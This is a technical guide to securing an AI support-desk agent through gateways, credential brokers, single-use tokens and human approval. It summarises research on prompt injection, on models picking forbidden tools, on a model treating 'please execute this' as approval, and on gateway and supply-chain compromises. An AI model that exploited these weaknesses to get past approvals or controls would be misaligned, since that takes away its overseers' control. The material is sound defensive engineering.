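The plan on the left uses both policies, and the one on the right uses only the owner policy. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand plan allows every exchange that the left-hand plan allows. The agent policy therefore cannot give the agent access that the owner policy would have withheld.

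Agent rules cannot expand the plan, because they cannot expand any of its stages. An agent rule cannot make a call eligible, and it can only move the gate result from permit towards deny. An extra condition joined with "and" cannot match more records, the smallest of several limits cannot exceed the owner's limit, and the fields common to two lists cannot outnumber those on either list. The order of the rules makes no difference, so nobody has to work out which policy file loads first. The gateway's credential sets a separate outer limit, because the back end will refuse anything the credential does not cover.

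The result compares what the plans allow, not the answers they produce. A narrower search can return an invoice that a wider search missed because of the record limit. The result also does not cover partial masks, because showing the first six digits of a card is neither stricter nor looser than showing the last four.

It depends on five groups of assumptions, any of which could fail on the broadband ticket:

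| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The platform attaches the identity, and every call and answer passes through the gateway | The agent has another route to the ledger |
| The rules and trusted facts stay fixed during the decision, and the gateway refuses calls that no owner rule permits | The customer number changes halfway through |
| Every stage behaves as defined | The billing system ignores an added search condition |
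| Dropping or lowering a value in an update can only restrict the update | A missing priority resets to "normal" |
| A deferred call sends nothing, and approval covers only the call that the gateway held | The refund amount changes after approval |

Even if all of these hold, the owner policy may be wrong. If the billing team forgets the condition on the customer, the agent can read everyone's invoices without breaking the tier-refinement result. Automated analysis finds some mistakes. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) ran an analyser on a customer-service policy with eight operations and found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because that operation's prerequisites conflicted with another rule. But a missing condition creates no conflict, and no analyser can detect that the billing team meant to include it. A better test is to create two fictitious customers and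 have the agent request one's invoices while working on the other's ticket.

The result also covers only one call at a time. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to send email, yet should not do one after the other. Muruaga's system also narrows access by intersection, and it adds a list of forbidden combinations that can only grow as one agent delegates to another. It checks each action against what has already happened in the session.

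To test this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly into the agent's work, so the outcome did not depend on whether the model resisted. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. The rate of successful data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four areas, while the share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another. A support desk has to read private data and then send messages, so it would need a narrower rule, such as one that forbids sending anything to anyone except the customer on the ticket.

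### Hiding tools by role

A simpler gateway decides using only the agent's role. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), Uppala describes a proxy that gives each tool a label, such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent a signed token stating its role. When an agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those the agent's role may use. The proxy checks the role again when the agent calls a tool, because a model can call one that wasn't on its list.

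Uppala tested three models on 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using a forbidden tool. With every tool visible and no guidance, they chose a forbidden one in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. A prompt listing the permitted tools and forbidding the rest reduced this to between 4% and 37%, depending on the model. With the proxy the rate was zero, which follows from the design and would be true of any model. The prompt's failure rate is more informative, though it is probably higher than in ordinary use because the experiment forced the models to choose a tool. In a separate test with easier requests, where models could decline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose no tool for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy, with or without the proxy.

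The proxy is fast, with a median processing time of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single test machine, and a short list of tools also prevents some pointless calls. At the broadband company, the proxy would keep the agent from using the refund tool. But the agent's role has to include reading invoices, and the proxy as Uppala describes it doesn't check whose invoices the agent requests or which fields come back. Role checks are a good first stage for the gateway, but it must also inspect the arguments and control what the response contains.

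### Tokens for one action

Another design issues a separate permission for each action. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system checks a proposed call and, if it passes, gives the agent a signed token tied to the agent, the session, the action, the resource and a stated purpose. Their example token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The gateway checks the token before forwarding the call, so an intruder who steals it gains very little.

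The system also checks where sensitive arguments came from. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read, and allows it if the recipient also appears in the user's instructions. On AgentDojo, this and the other checks reduced the rate of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the checks lowered task completion by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks used arguments that the policy's author had not marked as sensitive. On a support desk, the customer's message is both the instruction and the untrusted content, so the company should send a refund to the original payment method in the billing records, even if the customer asks for a different account.

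Tokens can be tied to an action more tightly than this. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a pass for one exact action, identified by a fingerprint. A request with a different fingerprint needs a new pass, even if it is a smaller version of the same request. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the token also records the state of the data behind the decision, so it becomes void if a colleague refunds the £38 by phone before the executor acts. The executor holds the token and the agent has only its proposal, which suits a triage agent better than giving it a token.

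Single-use tokens don't stop an agent from repeating a call, because it can ask for a new token. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that a checker rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token within one running process. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe a case where a payment succeeds but the confirmation is lost. The agent tries again, the issuer creates a fresh token, and the customer is paid twice, £76 in total. This can happen without an attacker and without either token being reused. Across 10,152 runs with three model families, uncertain outcomes of this kind often led agents to repeat an equivalent call.

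Xu and colleagues' remedy is to keep a permanent record of each authorisation. The record identifies the person, the operation and its complete arguments, the target, the confirmation that allowed the operation, and the number of permitted uses. A repeated request is matched to the existing record and doesn't add to the permitted uses. Before calling the payment system, the executor marks the use as prepared and assigns it a key. If the executor crashes, it retries with the same key, and a payment system that recognises the key returns the earlier result without paying again. If the payment system ignores such keys, the record still limits how many payments the executor may start, but it can't guarantee that only one takes place.

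They also built a version that keeps the record on a server and sends no self-contained token, and it protected against repeats equally well. A company with a single gateway therefore has good reason to keep the record on the server and avoid the extra work of tokens. Tokens are more useful when the gateway and the executor run separately and the executor needs proof of what the gateway decided. Even then, a valid signature proves only who issued the token, and a gateway with a mistaken policy will still issue valid tokens.

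Cloud platforms set a minimum lifetime for credentials. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives a minimum of 900 seconds for Amazon's temporary credentials, so the gateway itself has to enforce any shorter limit, such as 30 seconds for an action.

### When the gateway is down

The contact form does not depend on the agent, so tickets continue to arrive during a gateway outage. The agent cannot read or label them, because it does both through the gateway. New tickets wait in order of arrival for staff to sort by hand, as they did before the company had an agent. Deferred calls expire, and drafts stay unsent.

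The gateway should refuse a call whenever it cannot complete its checks, even if most of the gateway is still running. In Millstone and colleagues' model, a failure to establish identity, load a policy or evaluate a rule stops the call. Muruaga applies the same rule to the audit record, so an action that the system cannot record does not happen.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) does the opposite: if one of its checks crashes, the call goes ahead, so that a programming error in the check does not block legitimate work. This is reasonable for an experiment on whether checks help agents complete tasks. At a support desk, it would let anyone whose message crashed a check get a call through unchecked.

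Keeping a backup connection to the billing system for outages would give the agent a route around the gateway, and a credential for it, all year. Safety would then depend on nobody activating the connection at the wrong time. The executor should also refuse signed tokens while the issuer is down. It can still verify the signature, but it can't check whether a single-use token has been revoked or already used.

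When the gateway refuses a call, customers may have to wait longer for help. Most can wait a few hours for a £38 refund, and that delay does less harm than sending out another customer's details, which the company cannot recall. But a customer whose medical alarm depends on a failing line can't safely wait in an unsorted queue. The company therefore needs staff who can take over triage at short notice, and a way to find urgent tickets without the agent, such as a box on the contact form for customers who rely on their connection for safety.

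The agent also has to stop after repeated failures or refusals. Podala Narasimha recommends a circuit breaker that halts the agent at that point and passes the case to a person. When the gateway comes back after an outage, the agent should reread each unfinished ticket, because staff may have dealt with it in the meantime. If the outage interrupted a refund, the executor must first check whether the payment went through.

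## Keeping credentials and live data out of the agent's reach

The gateway can approve a search for the customer's £38 invoices, but the billing system accepts only requests that include a credential. The agent has none, so a program called a credential broker must add one after the request leaves the agent's machine. The broker can be part of the gateway or a separate service behind it.

### How a broker completes a call

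Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, a guide from a company that maintains an open-source broker, describes the sequence. On the broadband ticket, with the gateway's check added, it would run like this:

1. The agent requests the customer's invoices. The request contains no secret, or only a placeholder where a key would normally go.
2. The network delivers the request to the gateway instead of the billing system.
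3. The gateway establishes which agent is calling and decides whether to permit the call.
4. The broker finds the billing credential, decrypts it and adds it to the request.
5. The billing system receives an ordinary authenticated request and answers it.
6. The gateway trims the answer and returns it to the agent, which never receives the key.

Placeholders are useful for agents that run existing tools, since those tools expect a key. Infisical's broker replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in the outgoing request, so it doesn't have to be configured for each service's login format. That is too permissive for a support desk, because the agent could read a key inserted into the text of a ticket note. The broker should replace the placeholder only in the field that carries the login, and should remove the key from any response that repeats it. A triage agent with a fixed list of typed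 calls doesn't need placeholders, because the connector writes the request to the billing system.

Hiding a key from the agent does not limit what the key can do. A stranger who controls the agent could still have the broker authenticate a request for everybody's invoices, so the gateway has to check the request's arguments before the broker authenticates it.

### What a thief gains

The draft specification *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) compares this kind of proxy with two alternatives. The broker can use its long-lived credential to obtain a token that lasts seconds or minutes, which the agent presents directly to the service. For old systems that accept only permanent keys, the broker can give the agent the real key and schedule its cancellation.

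| Arrangement | Secret on the agent's machine | What a thief can do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Broker adds the credential | A pass to the gateway | Make the calls this agent may make, if he can reach the gateway |
| Short-lived token | A working token for the billing system | Anything the token covers, until it expires |
| Short-lived token tied to a private key | The token and the private key | Nothing with the token alone |
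| Real key, cancelled later | The key itself | Anything the key covers, indefinitely if the cancellation fails |

To tie a token to a private key, the agent creates a key pair and gives the public key to the broker, which records it in the token. The agent then signs each call with the private key. A thief who copies both the token and the private key can still use the token. This method also doesn't protect against someone who controls the agent while it is running, because the agent will sign calls for him.

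For triage, a proxy is a better choice than short-lived tokens, though Hartman recommends tokens wherever a service supports them and keeps the proxy as a fallback. A proxy adds a network hop to every call, can become a bottleneck, and has to handle each service's request format. Those are good reasons to prefer tokens if an agent makes hundreds of calls in a row to many services. But a triage agent reads a few facts per ticket from two or three systems, and its gateway has to handle their formats anyway. With a token, the agent would also need a network route to the billing system and would receive the untrimmed answer.

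The agent still has to prove its identity to the gateway. In Hartman's design, it uses a certificate that lasts an hour by default and cannot be renewed, so the agent must prove its identity again to get another. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires that the language model have no access to the agent's credentials, so the program that runs the model holds them instead. This keeps the credentials from the model only if it has no tool for reading that program's files, memory or settings.

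### Tying access to one customer

The gateway serves every customer, so its billing credential can usually read every customer's invoices. A customer-bound token limits each call to the data of the person who wrote the ticket.

When the customer logs in, the company's identity service checks her password and second factor and issues a token to the website. When the agent starts on her ticket, the platform sends that token and the agent's identity to the identity service and receives a new token. This procedure, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, is an existing standard. Hartman uses it, as do Kasselman and colleagues. For triage, the new token should name the customer, the agent acting for her, the ticket, the permitted operations and an expiry time, and only the gateway and the systems behind it should accept it. The platform attaches the token to each call, as it does her customer number.

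A ticket often stays open longer than the customer's login lasts. If she complains at nine in the morning and the agent returns to her case at four, her original token will have expired. The platform can keep a signed record that a logged-in customer opened the ticket, and the identity service can use that record to issue a new token for each period of work. The service should stop issuing tokens for the ticket once it is closed.

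Email is harder to handle because a sender's address is poor proof of identity. The agent can still classify, prioritise and route an emailed complaint, but its token should not name a customer, so it cannot read any account. It can draft a reply asking the customer to log in. This will annoy some customers and delays the refund, but it stops a stranger from obtaining a customer's billing history by writing in her name. If a customer asks about her mother's account, her token does not cover it, and a member of staff has to establish whether she may act for her mother.

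Row-level rules in the database provide a second check. The gateway passes the customer number to the database at the start of each query, and the database adds the condition that every row must belong to that customer. If a connector leaves the brackets out of a search, as in the earlier example of invoices that are for £38 or pending, the database still returns only that customer's rows.

These row-level rules have some well-known gaps. In the PostgreSQL database, they don't apply to administrators or, by default, to the account that owns the table, so the gateway must connect through a different account. Programs also often reuse database connections to save time. If the previous ticket's customer number stays set on a reused connection, the database will return the wrong customer's invoices. The gateway should therefore set the number for one transaction only, and a query without a number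 should return nothing.

The two checks are also not fully independent, because the gateway supplies the number to both. If the database verified the customer-bound token itself, it would catch a wrong number from the gateway. Many companies rent their billing system from a supplier and cannot add such rules, so they have to rely on the gateway to check each returned record.

### The network around the agent

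A broker is useful only if the agent cannot bypass it. Hartman would deny the agent's machine any network connection to the secrets store, any permission to read from it, and any files containing credentials. Many cloud providers offer temporary credentials to any program running on a machine that has been assigned a role, so the agent's machine should not have one.

A setting on the agent's machine directs its traffic to Infisical's broker, but a program can ignore that setting. Hartman therefore wants the network to enforce the route, for example with a firewall that blocks direct connections to the services behind the broker. For a triage agent, the firewall can block all connections except those to the gateway. Infisical also recommends running the agent and the broker on separate machines, because containers on the same machine share an operating system kernel, and a single flaw in it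 could expose the broker's keys.

The gateway can also forward calls to the language model, which usually runs at an outside supplier, so the agent needs only one outbound connection. This also keeps the model key off the agent's machine. The program that forwards model calls should run separately from the billing broker, so that a flaw in it does not expose the billing key.

Blocking can fail without anyone noticing, so Hartman suggests comparing the service's log with the gateway's. If the billing system answered a call that the gateway never recorded, somebody is using the credential through another path.

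Test and production need separate cloud accounts, each with its own network, broker and keys. If they share an account, one mistaken permission can connect them, whereas separate accounts stay unconnected until somebody deliberately links them. A production system should also reject every test credential, which Cline's publishing channels failed to do.

Developers will be tempted to copy real tickets into the test account because invented tickets are tidier than the ones customers write. Copying real tickets puts customer data under weaker controls. Staff should remove names, addresses and account numbers before copying a ticket, and any ticket that still identifies someone should stay in production.

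### Where the gateway gets its answers

The gateway can read invoices from the billing system's live interface or from a copy. A *replica* is a second database that continuously applies the changes made to the original. A *snapshot* is a copy taken at set times, such as every hour. A *curated view* contains only the fields and rows the company has chosen for a purpose, and it can be built on any of the others.

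| Source | Load on live systems | Staleness | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interface | Every read | Usually none | Whatever the interface returns |
| Replica | Very little | Usually seconds, but longer if copying falls behind | Usually every table in full |
| Scheduled snapshot | A burst at each copy | Up to the interval between copies, plus copying time | Everything copied, including records since deleted |
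| Curated view | As for its source | As for its source, or since its last refresh | Only the chosen fields and rows |

Load is a fairly weak argument for using copies of live data. A desk that handles 5,000 tickets a day with four reads per ticket makes 20,000 reads a day, or about one every four seconds, and a billing system can easily look up one customer's invoices at that rate. Wide searches and an agent stuck in a loop are more dangerous, but the gateway can refuse the searches and limit the rate of calls.

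During an area outage, thousands of customers may write within a few minutes, just when engineers most need the network management system. The company can publish a short list of known faults every minute and have the gateway answer from that list instead of querying the system.

Copies also lack the live system's logic. The billing system's code may calculate that a charge is "pending", while the underlying table contains only two dates and a number. A connector that reads the replica has to reproduce that calculation and will give wrong answers if the billing team changes the original. A curated view maintained by the billing team avoids this problem and keeps card numbers out of the copy.

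The broadband desk could sensibly use a curated view on a replica for older invoices and live reads for anything that affects money today.

### A refund the snapshot has missed

Suppose the company uses hourly snapshots for everything. The customer phones, and at 2:00 p.m. a colleague refunds the £38 but doesn't notice her open ticket. The agent reaches the ticket at 2:10 and reads a snapshot from 1:30, which shows two charges and no refund. It drafts a reply saying the company still owes her £38, and proposes a refund. If the executor pays it, she will have received £76 instead of £38.

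A snapshot would often miss recent events. If the company takes one every *T* minutes and the agent looks at a random moment, an event that happened *a* minutes ago is missing with probability 1 − *a*/*T*, provided *a* is less than *T*. With hourly snapshots, a ten-minute-old refund is missing with probability 1 − 10/60, or about 83%, even if copying takes no time. Snapshots every five minutes would include that refund but would usually miss one made a minute ago.

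The permanent record of authorisations would not prevent the second payment, because the colleague's refund never went through the gateway, so the executor has to read the live ledger immediately before it pays.

The draft needs a live read too, because a false statement about money can mislead the customer even if no payment follows. The gateway should put a time on every answer, such as "correct at 1:30 p.m.", but a model can overlook a timestamp, so it is safer to answer questions about recent charges and refunds only from the live interface. If that interface is down, the draft can say that the company is checking the customer's charges. A replica that is fifteen minutes behind causes the same error as a snapshot, so the gateway also has to measure the delay and stop using the replica when the delay is too long.

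The live ledger will show that the company issued a refund at 2:00 p.m., but the customer's bank may not show the money for several days. The reply should say that the company has sent the refund, not that the customer has received it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

The main objection to a gateway is that it keeps every key in one place. An intruder who breaks into the triage agent will find little to steal and try the gateway next. Critics can point to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that routes requests to model suppliers and holds the keys for those suppliers.

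LiteLLM's build system used Trivy, a security scanner, without pinning it to a specific version. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer report in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that a compromised copy of Trivy apparently ran during a scan and gave attackers the credentials for publishing releases. Those credentials were permanent, and every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets it didn't need.

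On 24 March 2026, the attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the Python package registry. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched a machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to a domain that LiteLLM does not own. FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) noted at 13:03 UTC that the project owner's account had closed the public GitHub report as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion, so users could not rely on the supplier's own channel for a warning.

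Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) relays Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, which is compatible with PyPI's total if it covers only part of the period. PyPI's duration is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check. A company that searched its records for only the first 40 minutes could miss an infected machine.

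The number of victims is less certain. Mercor, a recruiting company that supplies experts to AI developers, confirmed an incident and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Hartman says the wider campaign stole more than 300 gigabytes of credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities, but cites no source for those figures.

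The incident only partly supports the objection. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official gateway image were not affected, because that image pinned the versions of its components. The malware reached machines that installed the package without pinning its version, including those that used LiteLLM only as a library. It took whatever each machine held, so an infected gateway that held every key would have exposed all of them.

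A flaw published a month later shows more directly that a gateway can be a target. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) describes an SQL injection flaw in how LiteLLM's gateway checked callers' keys. Someone without a key could read the gateway's database, and perhaps change it, and so reach the credentials the gateway managed. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM Exposes Risk of Secret and Key* (2026) relays a report from the security company Sysdig that attackers began trying to exploit the flaw about 36 hours after it was disclosed.

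### Reducing what a broken gateway gives away

A company without a gateway keeps all these keys on machines that process strangers' messages. Moving the keys to a gateway takes them off the most exposed machines, but it means a break-in at the gateway would do more damage. Five measures can limit that damage.

Hartman splits the broker into a component that decides on requests and one that holds credentials, and says that compromising one does not give an intruder the other. This is true of the keys, but an intruder who can sign approvals can have the credential component issue him working tokens. The split would help against a flaw like the one in April, provided the part that checks callers could not query the store of secrets. A company can also run a separate broker for each system, so that a break-in at the network broker exposes no billing key. But if all the brokers install the same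 malicious package, it will compromise all of them.

**Hardware-held keys.** Some hardware can sign requests with a key that no program can copy out. Malware that collects keys and sends them elsewhere, as LiteLLM's did, would get nothing usable from it. Malware running on the broker could still have the hardware sign requests, but only while it remains there. The larger problem is that many services accept only a permanent key sent with each request, so the broker must have that key in readable form.

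Each backend key should have only the permissions its task needs. The key for reading invoices should not be able to issue refunds, and the refund key should have a daily limit set in the payment system. These restrictions reduce the loss even if every protection on the gateway fails, although some suppliers offer only keys with broad permissions. Protection is strongest if the billing system requires the customer-bound token as well as the broker's key. A thief with only the key could then read nothing, and one who controlled the gateway could read only the accounts of customers whose tickets the agent was working on. The identity service has to run outside the gateway, or a thief who controlled the gateway could issue the tokens himself.

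**Pinned dependencies.** PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Pinning LiteLLM alone is not enough, because other packages can install it. Hnyk counted 2,337 packages that depended on it, and 88% of them had version rules that allowed the malicious releases. A lock file fixes the version and fingerprint of every component, including those installed by other packages. PyPI also recommends refusing releases less than, for example, three days old, a delay that would have been more than enough to avoid the malicious releases in March.

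Pinning a version also keeps its existing flaws. After the attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on a malware-free version such as 1.82.6. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected by the April flaw. That range includes both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0, the first malware-free release after the attack. PyPI therefore advises combining a waiting period with a scan for known vulnerabilities, so that security fixes can skip the wait.

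Short-lived tokens and fast revocation can limit how long a stolen credential works. The first report reached PyPI an hour and 19 minutes after the upload. A fifteen-minute token stolen at the start would have expired by then, while a permanent key would still have worked. But automated malware can use a token within seconds, and a company can't revoke a credential until it learns of the theft. Hartman adds that services cache earlier authorisation decisions, so some will accept a token for a while after it is revoked. Datadog Security Labs advises treating every credential on an affected machine as exposed. A single gateway makes those credentials easier to replace, because the company can work from one list of keys instead of searching every agent's settings.

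Restricting the gateway's own outbound connections would also have helped in March. A gateway that can contact only the billing system, the network management system and the model supplier cannot send its keys to an unfamiliar domain. The restriction is easy to set up because a gateway has few legitimate destinations, all known in advance.

Narrow grants and restricted outbound connections are the most valuable of these measures because they don't depend on the company noticing the attack. The objection is strong when a company uses neither, because a gateway with all-powerful keys and open internet access is the target that critics describe.

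### The state of the standards

No finished standard specifies a credential broker for agents. Hartman's specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an individual's proposal, not the product of an IETF working group. Version 00 appeared on 29 March 2026 and expires on 30 September. A supplier's claim to comply with it therefore means very little.

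The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, has more support. The IETF's WIMSE group, which deals with how programs identify themselves to each other, adopted it and by September 2026 had replaced it with the group's own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the subject, so the contents may still change. The July version deals mainly with how agents prove who they are and obtain authority, and it calls permanent API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

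Two other drafts from July 2026 come closer to customer-bound access. Sweeney proposes tying tokens to particular operations and resources and keeping the underlying credentials from the agent. A single revocation would also cancel everything derived from what was revoked. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines existing extensions to record a user's consent and track that user's authority as one agent delegates to another.

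A company building a gateway now does not need to wait for any of them. The IETF has already published standards for exchanging one token for another (RFC 8693) and for tying a token to a private key (RFC 9449). The company has to define what "one customer, one ticket" means in its own systems.

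## From proposal to approved action

The agent has found two £38 charges on the customer's account and can now propose a refund of one. The executor pays only after the proposal passes several checks and a rule or a person accepts it.

### The refund as a typed proposal

| Field | On this ticket | Check before anyone considers it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Refund to the original payment method | The operation is on the triage agent's list |
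| Customer | Her customer number | The platform supplied it, not the agent |
| Invoice | The second of this month's two charges | It is hers, the payment has cleared, and nobody has refunded it |
| Amount | £38 | It does not exceed the charge |
| Evidence | The numbers of both invoices and of her message | Each one exists, and the gateway can fetch it |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. tomorrow | It is no later than the company's maximum |

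The form has no field for a bank account, so no message can persuade the agent to fill one in.

The gateway validates the proposal against the live ledger. If a check fails, the gateway returns its usual generic failure to the agent. If every check passes, it stores a copy that nobody can edit and returns a pending status. A rule may accept the refund at once. Otherwise, the gateway defers it and queues the proposal for the billing team. The agent can label the ticket and begin a draft in the meantime.

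After approval, the executor checks the live ledger one last time and instructs the payment system, which returns a receipt with a reference, an amount and a time. Xu and colleagues require the receipt to carry the same key that the executor sent with the payment, and their system marks the approval as used only after comparing the two. The gateway then gives the agent the status and date of the refund. Until then, the agent can write in its draft only that the company is looking into the charge.

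### The dropped connection

For the fault on her line, the simplest proposal is a ticket for network support with the record of dropped connections attached. An engineer reads it and decides what to do. A line test can also be a typed proposal, like the refund.

Some faults come from a wrong setting. The equipment in her street might be running her line faster than its length allows. Many companies keep such settings in files, and a deployment program copies the approved files to the equipment. Podala Narasimha recommends sending an agent's changes through this process. The agent submits an edit as a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can inspect before it takes effect. An engineer sees the old and new settings side by side, along with the result of a trial run, and accepts or rejects the edit. The deployment program holds the credential for the equipment, and the engineer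 can restore the old file if needed.

Podala Narasimha sorts tools into those that observe, propose and act, and advises offering a "propose" version of every tool that acts. In production, the agent may propose freely because a person reviews each proposal. A direct change needs approval, and the agent can't delete anything.

This is safe only if submitting an edit doesn't run anything with authority. Many projects start automated checks as soon as somebody opens a pull request, and Cline's experience shows the risk of automated jobs that outsiders can influence. The checks on an agent's edits should run without production credentials, because otherwise the agent could reach production indirectly by proposing an edit.

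An approved change can still be the wrong one. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that, with no attacker involved, keeps restarting a service when the fault is in a database the service depends on. The equivalent on a customer's line would be resetting it for a week while water gets into a damaged cable. To prevent this, the circuit breaker described earlier also trips when a change fails to improve the signal that prompted it. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well this works.

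### What makes an approval sound

Adding an approval button is the easy part, because agent frameworks already let developers pause an action until somebody clicks "approve" (Turan, 2026, *Oversight Has a Capacity*).

Approval must come from an authorised person whom the agent cannot influence or impersonate. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three current models to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action, but one treated the bare request "please execute this" as approval. A customer's message saying "billing has agreed to this" could have the same effect on a support desk. Millstone and colleagues therefore hold the call for approval on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge. A second agent cannot replace the person, because two agents that can approve each other's requests can together approve anything. The gateway should also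 choose the approver, since the agent might pick the most lenient one.

The approver must see the exact content of the action, and the approval must apply only to that content. Jing's first implementation tied each approval to a description of the action rather than to the file that would run. In two of seven tests, a file altered after approval ran and deleted a decoy. Jing then had the gate and the executor compare the file's fingerprint with the one recorded at approval, and no altered file ran in any of the seven tests. Without this check, an approver could accept a £38 payment and the executor could pay £380. The fingerprint has to cover every field. Millstone and colleagues say that their production system also ties an approval to the policy version, but their released prototype omits parts of a held call and never resumes one.

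A reviewer may think a proposed £38 payment should be £19. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who changes its details before it runs. Under Millstone and colleagues' rules, an approval cannot change the held call, so the reviewer would have to refuse the £38 and submit a new proposal, which at least makes clear who chose the new amount.

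Each approval should work only once. In one version of Jing's system, approvals stayed valid after use, and the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse them. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The recorded decisions had looked ordinary, so the fault came to light only when the tests replayed a used approval. If approvals at the broadband company were reusable, somebody could resubmit June's approval in July and collect another £38. The executor has to record each use itself, outside the agent's own history, because an agent that crashes may resume from an earlier copy of its session that contains the approval but no record of the payment (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

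An approval request also needs a deadline, after which it is denied if no one has answered. Jing's gate denies unanswered requests after a fixed time and does not attribute the denial to any individual. If unanswered requests were approved instead, an attacker could send them when staff were away, such as on a Friday evening. The company may still owe the customer her £38 when a proposal expires, so the ticket should stay open and go back to staff.

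The last requirement is that an approved action must not be executed twice. A lost payment confirmation can cause a second refund, as described earlier, and so can an approver who clicks again because the page hangs. If the system records two approvals, each authorises a payment, and the customer receives £76. Xu and colleagues require repeated confirmations of the same request to return the same identifier, so that two clicks count as one decision. They also keep cancellations and payments in one ledger. If another employee withdraws the approval just as the executor starts, the ledger records one before the other, and the executor pays only if its entry comes first.

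### What the approver needs to see

Suppose the agent's summary reads "Customer charged £38 twice, refund one", but the second invoice is for another line she pays for, at her mother's house. The proposal passes every check in the table, because the invoice is hers, she has paid it and nobody has refunded it. An approver who reads only the summary cannot notice the mistake, but one who sees both invoices can tell from the line numbers that the charges are for different lines.

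The gateway should fetch the invoices itself and show them beside the customer's own message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can see what is happening without relying on the agent. It also warns of anchoring, where people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The screen should therefore show the invoices and message first and the agent's summary last.

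*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the extra information helps. Eighty volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had stated. In one scenario, the user wants the auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless, but the file contains raw invoice rows that the agent copied several steps earlier. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

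| What the screen showed | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence linked to its source events | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

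Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The evidence is therefore stronger for including source records than for any particular layout.

Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the violating requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 on each of the last two screens. Refunds should be easier to judge, because the relevant history is usually two invoices and a message.

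### Approval by habit

People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved those seven 40.3% of the time.

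That figure may include extra help that participants welcomed, so it isn't a pure error rate. In that group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Personal preference matters less for a billing reviewer, because whether the company owes the £38 is a question of fact.

Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and left ten for the participant, who approved 46.1% of the overreaching ones. A third group wrote rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions. All three groups reported feeling in control, so reviewers' confidence isn't good evidence that a company's review is working.

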